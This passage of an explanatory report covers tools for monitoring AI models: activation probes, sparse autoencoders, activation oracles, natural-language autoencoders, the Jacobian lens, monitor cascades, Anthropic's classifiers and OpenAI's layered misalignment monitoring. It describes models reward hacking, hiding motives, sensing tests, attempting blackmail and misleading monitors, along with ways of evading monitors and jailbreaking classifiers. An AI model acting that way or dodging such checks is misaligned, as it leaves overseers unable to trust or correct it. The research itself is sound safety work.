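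Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, and for Gemma-4-12B the gain over the two verbatim versions could be due to chance. The benefit was often larger when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. In those cases the simple gap between answers was a much weaker predictor, with its AUROC falling by as much as 0.275.

In a second task, an agent decided whether to accept a code change whose notes contained a planted instruction to accept it. The original run was again slightly better than the altered ones, at 0.94 against 0.93 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 against 0.79 for Gemma-4-12B.

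These results don't directly show whether reading a model's activations works better than running *another* model over the text, because every monitor in the study was the monitored model itself. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors with access to activations didn't consistently outperform those with only the text. The Gemini results fit this, since Flash classified prompts slightly better from the text than the probes did from its activations.

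Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a larger advantage for probes. Three other language models read the reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be harmful. Their AUROCs ranged from 66% to 88%, compared with an average of 92.5% for probes with maximum pooling. However, the researchers trained the probes for this task and only gave the language models instructions, so training may explain much of the difference. The evidence that probes need little compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they detect things a good text monitor can't.

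In the October study, Oldfield and colleagues also found that running the exact stored text through the same model again worked almost as well as using the live computations. Developers who want to check old conversations therefore mainly need to keep the old model.

### Probes for reward hacking

The Gemini probes look for misuse. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) applies probes to reward hacking, a form of misalignment in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work.

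Goodfire tested three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples include copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, but also reasoning about hidden tests. Counting such reasoning as hacking would produce a higher rate than counting only actual cheating.

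Goodfire built the probes by comparing activations on simple, artificial code examples and using the difference in means to find a direction that accompanies hacking. It then searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described a mapping program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the training code, so the probe must have picked up something broader than the style of those examples.

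But both passages discuss cheating rather than show a model doing it. An agent might produce the same signal when a user asks it to check someone else's code for rigged tests, so a good evaluation would need to include harmless cases like this.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks missed by language-model monitors that read the chain of thought. That would be valuable, especially now that models such as GPT-6 Astra write down less of the information useful for monitoring. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false positive rate and count the hacks each catches.

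Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found signs of reward hacking in models' activations while the models were still writing their outputs. The models had developed the behaviour through fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to detect than reward hacking that arises on its own.

Goodfire has also used probe signals to train models. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes maths tasks in which the models had a file of answers and were told not to open it. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise looking. So far it has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. Training against a probe carries the same danger as training against the chain of thought, because a model might learn to cheat in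 a way that the probe doesn't detect. A developer would want at least one other monitor that isn't used in training.

### Where probes fail

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what its developer intended. If all the fraudulent refund requests in the airline's training data were angry and all the honest ones were polite, a probe could score perfectly by detecting anger. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't prove that a probe identifies malicious content. The usual remedy is to include harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on legitimate security questions of this kind, and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of them, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts.

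Labels are another problem, and deception is probably the hardest behaviour to label. A security expert can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for help with an attack, but a lie and an honest mistake can have the same wording. To label a statement as a lie, someone has to know that the model had the correct information and misled the user anyway. Oldfield and colleagues got around this by running the model with and without a hint, but that works only for behaviour that researchers can switch on and off. Researchers could instead tell a model to lie and collect the activations, but the resulting probe might detect the instruction to lie and miss a model that lies without one.

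Probes can also fail on data that seems similar to their training data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful and harmless conversations and tested them on another, called Aegis. The AUROC was between 72% and 88% for five of the seven models, but worse than chance for Gemma-4-31B (46%) and Gemma-4-12B (31%).

Results improved considerably when the researchers trained a second classifier on how the probe's score rose, fell and fluctuated while the model was reasoning. For Gemma-4-12B, this raised the AUROC on Aegis from 31% to 80% without any training examples from Aegis, and to 93% with them. The 93% figure required labelled examples of the new kind of data, which a developer won't have for misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

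Updating the model can also break a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a text classifier is easy to reuse with a different model, while an activation monitor depends on how one particular version represents information. Suppose an update swapped the roles of the first two numbers in the toy example. The old probe would give the harmful token 0.12 and the harmless one 0.88. Real changes are usually less tidy, but the probe's scores still wouldn't show that its weights were out of date, so the developer has to test it after every update and refit it if necessary. Refitting on a few thousand texts takes little computation, but checking the new probe on realistic traffic takes longer.

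Finally, researchers running stress tests have produced models that behave badly without setting off the probes meant to catch them.

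## Tools that turn internal activations into features or words

A linear probe measures one property, which its developer must choose in advance. Suppose the airline trains a probe to detect fraudulent refund requests, and the refund agent later begins to treat every conversation as a test. The agent's activations may reflect this, but the fraud probe was not trained to detect it, and the airline would train a probe for test awareness only if it already suspected the problem. Researchers have therefore built more open-ended tools that turn a model's activations into labelled features or words to try to show what else it represents.

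### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features* out of the many it has learned. Each feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero for most features at any one token. The SAE computes the strengths from the activation *h* and rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where *b* is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

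loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of strength. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third can do so alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A combination that occurs often in the training text therefore tends to get its own feature, while a rare one may not.

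Training needs no labels and doesn't produce any. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it was most active and describes what they have in common. The label is a guess based on those examples.

An SAE can also miss the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which AI agents investigated a model with a hidden goal. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents behind the goal. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

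### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on three kinds of task:

- *Questions about conversations.* An instruction at the start of a conversation fixes some property, such as that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about that property.
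- *Classification.* The oracle answers questions with two possible answers.
- *Context prediction.* The oracle predicts the words before or after the activations, which requires no labels.

Adding the second and third tasks consistently improved the results. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the purpose of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

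It is hard to check whether an oracle has found anything that a reader of the text couldn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that. This is less of a problem for the Taboo result because the word never appears in the text, though the hints might reveal it.

The question can also influence the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can answer yes from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

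### Natural-language autoencoders

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. This helps in an audit, where the investigators often don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
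2. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and produces a vector ĥ.

The researchers train both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible on average. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because a description counts as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

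Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received this kind of vector as input. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the snippet's last activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to closer reconstructions, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

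The two copies could reach a high FVE with false descriptions by developing a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could predictably change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

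In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers could compare these descriptions with outside evidence, because they later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

But NLAs also invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check an NLA's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check its claims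 about the model's reasoning.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For each transcript, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's replies. They counted the model as aware in that transcript if any description referred to a test.

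According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real Claude.ai conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the figures, which supports the idea that the NLA was detecting something real.

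The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and they depend on which tokens the researchers sample. If 1% of a transcript's tokens would reveal awareness, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including one. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant passage.

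### The "global workspace" study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to get words from activations that takes less compute. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory proposing that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its processes at once. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in Claude, made up of *verbalizable* representations, which the model could put into words if the occasion arose.

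Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens), starts from the effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final-layer activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The scores for all the tokens in the model's vocabulary are then

scores = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, *U* is the matrix the model itself uses to choose its next token, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest scores give a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers call the representations that the lens identifies the *J-space*. It typically holds no more than about 25 active concepts at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

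Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider representation with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

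To monitor the J-space, a developer could choose words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" and raise a flag when their scores are high. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version of this on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, deception-related words appeared frequently near the start of the model's replies, and hardly ever in a clean version of the model. Safety training weakened the signal but didn't remove it. The signal was absent on other kinds of prompt, which is consistent with the model misbehaving only when coding.

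A list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. In one test, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud" because Claude had correctly recognised fabricated search results. In another, it showed "fake" as Claude decided to invent a software bug and report it as real. A monitor that looks for these words would flag both cases. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often such a monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic, where discussions of fake reviews and fraud are common.

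The lens also works poorly for concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Misbehaviour that has become automatic with practice might bypass the J-space.

The lens can still help researchers interpret safety tests. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the representations of words such as "fictional" and "scenario", Claude recognised the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test.

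### Results from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a misaligned model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model was also trained to hide its motive for this odd behaviour, and the agent succeeded if it discovered that motive.

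Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low, and the choice of layer helped the agents. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

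When agents could search the target's pretraining data, which included the documents describing the biases, text search worked well and NLAs added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When the researchers also gave them the data from later training, the agents mostly searched that data and did worse. In that case, NLAs helped.

A broader comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), also favoured tools that use only text. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The models had learned not to admit to these behaviours. The most effective tools used a second language model to write varied prompts for the target model, so that the investigating agent could look for the behaviour in the replies.

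Tools that read activations helped less overall. Of these, activation oracles did best, raising the detection rate for one behaviour from 0% to 88% on the models that were easiest to audit. In another case, an SAE produced a relevant clue about programming tests, but the agent never followed it up. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

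Activations may still contain useful information despite these results. Researchers had trained every target model to have a particular behaviour, and a good prompt can often bring out such a behaviour. Text-only tools may do worse on a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, but neither experiment tests this.

### Use before release and on live traffic

None of these publications documents any use of these tools on live traffic. Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers also ran them on stored conversations from real users, but only for comparison with the tests.

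| Tool | Work for each activation | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A few matrix operations | Audit experiments and checks on NLA findings |
| Activation oracle | A generated answer to each question | Experiments on test models |
| Natural-language autoencoder | About 500 generated tokens | Audits before release |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus the scoring of tokens | Scenarios from audits and deliberately misaligned models |

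The computation NLAs require is enough on its own to make them impractical for routine monitoring. An average Claude.ai reply is roughly 600 tokens long, and describing every token would require generating about 300,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

SAEs and the J-lens require little enough computation that they could be used live. Checking 30 chosen words with the J-lens takes about as much computation as running 30 linear probes at each layer. Evidence is lacking on how many harmful cases these tools would catch in real traffic and how many false alarms they would raise.

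If an audit with an NLA reveals a problem that nobody had thought to look for, the developer can collect examples and train an ordinary probe to monitor for it live. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a future reconstructor might produce such a probe directly from a written description.

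## Combining cheap and expensive monitors in stages

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it can raise too many false alarms for a service to act on its score alone. A language model that reviews whole conversations can use more context, but running one on all traffic could cost half as much as the service. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described a *cascade*, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and a more expensive one examines only what the cheap one passes on.

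### What a cascade costs

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of running the cheap and the expensive monitor on all traffic, as shares of the compute that the guarded model uses. If the cheap monitor passes on a share *p* of the traffic, then

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose a cheap monitor adds 1% to the cost of running a model and passes 5% of traffic to an expensive monitor, which would add 50% if it checked everything. Together they add 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5%. Running the expensive monitor on all traffic would cost about 14 times as much.

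Harmful requests are rare, so nearly everything the cheap monitor passes on is harmless, and *p* is roughly its false positive rate. A flag only triggers another check, so the developer can accept a rate of 5%, which would be intolerable if every flag blocked a user. This lets the developer set a low threshold and catch nearly all harmful requests. In this example, each extra percentage point of traffic passed on adds half a percentage point to the cost.

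### When both monitors have to agree

Suppose the service acts only if both monitors flag an exchange, and their recalls are 98% and 95%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, the combined recall is

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, or about 93%

The cascade therefore catches slightly less than either monitor would alone. Its recall cannot exceed 98%, however good the expensive monitor is, because that monitor never receives the cases the cheap one misses.

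The main benefit is fewer false alarms, because the monitors' false alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the cheap monitor flags 5% of harmless exchanges, the expensive one flags 1%, and their errors are independent, both flag only 0.05%.

Real monitors often get the same texts wrong. Both might wrongly flag a history student's question about nerve gas, especially if they were trained on similar examples. The pair's exact recall is the cheap monitor's recall multiplied by the expensive monitor's recall *on the cases that the cheap one flagged*, which may differ from 95%. The table shows how much the results can change.

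| How the errors overlap | Combined recall | False flags per million harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same exchange | 93% | 0 |
| Independent | 93.1% | 500 |
| As much as possible | 95% | 10,000 |

Overlap between the monitors' errors raises recall a little, because they miss the same cases instead of different ones. But it can also produce 20 times as many false alarms as a calculation that assumes independent errors would predict.

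The effect on recall reverses if a flag from *either* monitor is enough. The system then misses harm only when both monitors do, which happens in 0.1% of harmful cases if their errors are independent (2% × 5%) and in up to 2% if their errors overlap.

None of these figures applies to a skilled attacker. Someone who finds a wording that keeps the cheap monitor's score below its threshold can reuse it without ever triggering the expensive monitor.

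### Why Anthropic judges the request and reply together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues, who described the successor in January 2026, found two general weaknesses in that design. Attackers could spread a request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to word its reply so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which didn't receive the request.

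Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of very hard science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

The replacement is an *exchange classifier*. It scores the request alone, then scores the reply one batch of tokens at a time, together with everything that came before. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training.

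The new design used about 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model now checked the replies, but red-teamers found about half as many "high-risk" jailbreaks per attempt. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

To reduce compute, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the main classifier on all traffic, and screening accounted for 77% of that. This cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, although the newer main classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction. Because screening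 now used most of the remaining compute, the researchers tried replacing the smaller classifier with a probe.

### Training a probe for unfinished replies

Anthropic's linear probe reads the activations of every layer of the guarded model, and in tests it did worse when it read fewer layers. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training.

The first is smoothing, which averages the probe's logits over a rolling window of the latest 16 tokens. In deployment, a running average replaces the fixed window. Each new value mixes the previous average with the latest logit, so the software has to store only one number.

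The second change is to the loss. With z̄ₜ for the smoothed logit at token *t* and *y* for the label of the whole exchange, training minimises

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights *w*ₜ make the tokens that look most harmful count most. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strong this effect is.

Suppose two replies open with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Each exchange has a single label, so the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5. With the weights, a token with a logit of −4 counts about 1/400 as much as one at +2, so the probe can treat the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight, which makes sense when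 a single flag stops the reply.

Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. They also did better than the method in Anthropic's first system, which trained the output classifier on the highest score so far.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose material they had kept out of training. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than the Haiku classifier and fewer than the smaller classifier. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it shares the earlier classifiers' difficulty with dual-use questions.

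### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two classifiers gave only a modest improvement, even though it used more compute.

To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare how each pair of monitors ranked the recorded attacks. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two classifiers. This is a little surprising, because the probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier. The probe may differ because it uses the guarded model's activations instead of processing the text separately.

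The result shows only that the errors are more independent, which doesn't justify multiplying the two miss rates. The comparison used attack attempts, so it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms on ordinary traffic. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' measured performance, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

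They then used the probe alone for the clear cases and ran the classifier only when the probe's score passed a threshold. This cascade stopped more of the recorded attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used 100 times less compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, a 100-fold saving corresponds to running the classifier on about 1% of traffic.

The saving was smaller in production, where the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. By the same arithmetic, that is about an 18-fold saving over running the Haiku classifier on everything. Anthropic reports an eightfold reduction compared with the cascade of two classifiers, which fits the formula (0.43 / 0.055 ≈ 8). It also reports a 40-fold reduction compared with the original exchange classifier, which includes the gain from the newer Haiku model.

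The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't strictly require both monitors to agree. For each exchange that the probe passes on, it calculates

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −1, the result is 1.75. With a threshold of 0, for example, the system would stop the reply even though the classifier alone would have let it through. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.8 and the reply continues. Combining the scores lets the system catch some attacks that the classifier alone would miss, but the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe never passes on.

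### Refusals and red-team results

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to their version of the older design with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
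| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row matches the earlier invented example only by coincidence, because the row measures cost against the older design and the example measured it against the guarded model. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as Anthropic's first system did, the production system would add a little under 1%.

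In December 2025, Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate in a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scores real traffic without affecting users. The rate was 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million requests, some of which may be correct. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its first published system. But a later version of that older design had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture. The two systems in the middle of the table also refused fewer requests than the final one.

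Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Four attacks on the older design had done so, after 27 hours on average.

This is good evidence that the production system takes considerable effort to break, but much weaker evidence that it is more robust than the others, because the counts are so small. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's 0.019. The comparison between the exchange classifier and the older design also rests on small counts. If the two were equally robust, red-teamers would still find two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

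The tests also used different Claude models, and before the last two Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. Anthropic's bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a test finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who the testers are.

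Some of the successful jailbreaks during development came from bugs in the surrounding software, not from the classifiers' judgement. A cascade is more exposed to such bugs than a single monitor, because a fault in the step that passes cases from the cheap monitor to the expensive one could leave the expensive monitor idle without changing either monitor's score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system from end to end.

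### OpenAI's four layers

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's cascades both look for misuse, so neither addresses a model that learns during training to evade the probe. OpenAI's system is a cascade that looks for misalignment.

OpenAI published its description on 29 October 2026. The system has four layers, numbered from 0, and NDTV Profit gives an account of each:

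- **Layer 0, activation probes.** OpenAI sets these to catch as many possible problems as it can and accepts more false alarms as a result. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, they check every token the model generates.
- **Layer 1, a model-based reviewer.** A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Diario TI (2026) adds that it receives the same context the agent had when it acted.
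- **Layer 2, an investigative agent.** If the reviewer flags something, an agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can check what an evaluation was for, read the transcripts from before the agent's latest context window, and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
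- **Layer 3, automated investigation.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, other system records and past incidents.

The comparison with network logs could help in cases like the Mythos 5 incident, where the agent's reasoning misled the monitor, because a log of a connection to an outside address doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The logs are too bulky and hard to interpret to check for every conversation, which is probably why this comparison comes last.

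Traffic from reinforcement learning runs of frontier models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they miss too much there or flag too much. In the cost formula, *p* is 100% for this traffic, so OpenAI pays for a language model to review all of it. In both settings, a misbehaving agent could do a lot of damage inside the company.

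For these two kinds of traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. An agent can work for a long time between those points, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The checks run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for them. When a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. Hiding misbehaviour from an early layer of a cascade would be especially damaging, since later layers would never receive the hidden cases.

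For sensitive work, the security investigator decides after the cross-check in Layer 3 whether to alert a person. For work that skips that layer, the Layer 2 investigator can alert someone directly. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert if *paging* (urgent messages to staff on call) is switched on, but it often isn't. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Alerts from other traffic page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic, because there are still too many false alarms, even though adding layers has reduced them.

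How much OpenAI monitors depends on the model. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model runs with tools. For other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. A modified version of the monitoring covers outside customers' tool use with models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, but not through Chat Completions, one of the two interfaces developers use to send requests. By 18 November, OpenAI said its monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

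OpenAI's description contains no detection rates, according to Diario TI, so outsiders can't calculate the recall of the whole chain. If four layers each independently caught 95% of harmful cases, and all four had to flag a case before it reached a person, only 81% of harmful cases would reach one. That share would be higher for misbehaviour that all four layers detect easily, and could be far lower for unfamiliar kinds.

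### Estimating how much the probes miss

Reviewing only the activity that a monitor flags shows how often its alarms are right, but not which cases it missed. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Suppose the later layers and human reviewers confirm three cases of misbehaviour in one month's sample. Each missed case had a one-in-20 chance of landing in the sample, so the estimate for all unflagged activity is

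3 / 0.05 = 60 missed cases

A count of three is small enough that chance could easily have made it one or six. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number in the sample were 0.62, three or more would turn up 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would turn up equally often. Dividing both by 0.05 gives a 95% range of about 12 to 175 missed cases.

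The same sample gives an estimate of the probes' recall. If the probes correctly flagged 240 cases that month, their estimated recall is 240 / (240 + 60) = 80%, but the range is 58% to 95%. That is too wide for a company to judge whether its probes are good or mediocre.

More data would make the range much narrower relative to the estimate. If the sample contained 30 confirmed cases after ten months, the estimate would be 600 missed cases, with a range of about 400 to 860. Even if a month's sample contained no confirmed cases, there could still be up to about 60 missed cases that month, at 95% confidence.

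The sample also uses compute. In the example at the start of this section, sending on 5% of the unflagged traffic raises the monitors' total compute from 3.5% to about 5.9% of the model's.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every case in the sample. If it catches only 80%, the figure of 60 rises to 75, and if it misses the same cases as the probes, the estimate will be too low. The range also assumes that cases occur independently. When hundreds of agents take part in one incident, they produce many related transcripts, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. The sample comes only from traffic that the probes screen, so it gives no estimate for frontier training runs or internal Codex use.

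Random sampling measures common failures much better than rare ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If an agent escapes its sandbox once in a year and the probes miss it, there is a 95% chance that the transcript won't be in the sample.

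## What happens after a monitor raises a flag

Depending on the service, a flag can stop a single reply, pause an agent or lead to the user losing their account. The quickest interventions take effect while the model is still writing. Action against the whole account is the slowest and the most severe for the user.

### Refusing a request or stopping a reply

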